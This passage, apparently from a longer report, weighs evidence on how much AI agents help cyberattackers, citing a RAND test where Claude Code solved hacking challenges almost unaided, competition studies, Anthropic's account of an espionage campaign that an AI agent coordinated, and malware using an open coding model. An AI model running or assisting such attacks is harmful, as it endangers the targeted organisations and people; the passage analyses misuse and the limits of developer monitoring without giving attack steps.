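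The researchers used simple instructions with no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. This is very strong evidence that the agent could do the work almost alone. The new test didn't measure uplift, because RAND didn't recruit novices for it and compare them with a group that had no AI.

The title's conclusion about novices is still reasonable. If simple instructions are enough, someone who can install Claude Code could probably get the same result without understanding the attack. But the researchers knew that every challenge had a solution, and they knew what success looked like. A novice attacking a real company would also have to choose a target, recognise false progress and avoid being caught.

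The jump from the first study to the second also has more than one cause. The models were newer, and they worked as agents instead of answering questions in a chat. A trial that gave some people the older models in an agent would help separate these two causes. In one case, a model also started from progress that a different model had left on the target.

Other studies suggest that people with more expertise can gain more. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a competition run by Hack The Box, a security training company, with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that didn't. Experienced teams gained from the agents, while less-skilled teams did worse. This seems to contradict RAND's larger estimate for novices, but the competition wasn't a randomised trial, so the teams with AI may have differed from the others in ways besides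 their use of it.

The way people ask for help may explain part of the disagreement. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied 2,299 messages between competitors and an AI assistant. Many teams planned to work with the assistant but handed it whole tasks once under pressure. Experts gave it more technical detail and got better results. RAND's test with Claude Code suggests that this advantage shrinks when an agent can solve the task from a simple request. An expert who can get a stalled agent working again may still help a great deal on harder targets.

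### What real attackers have used

The best-documented attacks involve general-purpose models. The clearest case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic says it disrupted in November 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, not a purpose-built criminal model or a version that Anthropic had made more permissive for them.

Anthropic later gave the campaign the maximum score of 100 on its risk scale, even though the attackers had used about as many techniques as actors it rated medium risk. They stood out because an AI agent coordinated the attack. Anthropic had matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, but the catalogue has no entry for an agent that runs the operation and decides what to do next. Counting techniques can therefore miss a model's most important contribution.

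Attackers have also used open models. In November 2025, Google's threat analysts described malware that Russian state hackers had used against Ukraine. The malware used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model trained for programming, to generate commands. This is evidence that an attacker found an ordinary model useful, but generating individual commands is a much smaller role than coordinating a campaign.

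The evidence for purpose-built criminal models is weaker. According to Forescout, criminals have largely abandoned them. Xanthorox may be only a wrapper that passes its users' requests to someone else's general model.

Press reports often don't make clear whether an AI agent ran a whole attack or a chatbot helped write one script. Engadget, for instance, attributes days of disruption at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to an "AI-powered hack", which could mean either.

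Developers' reports are also a biased sample of misuse. Anthropic can monitor what people do with Claude on its own service, but not what a criminal does with an open model on a private computer. This may be part of why general commercial models dominate the documented cases.

This blind spot will matter more as open models improve. Haigh expects open models with cyber skills comparable to Astra's during 2027.
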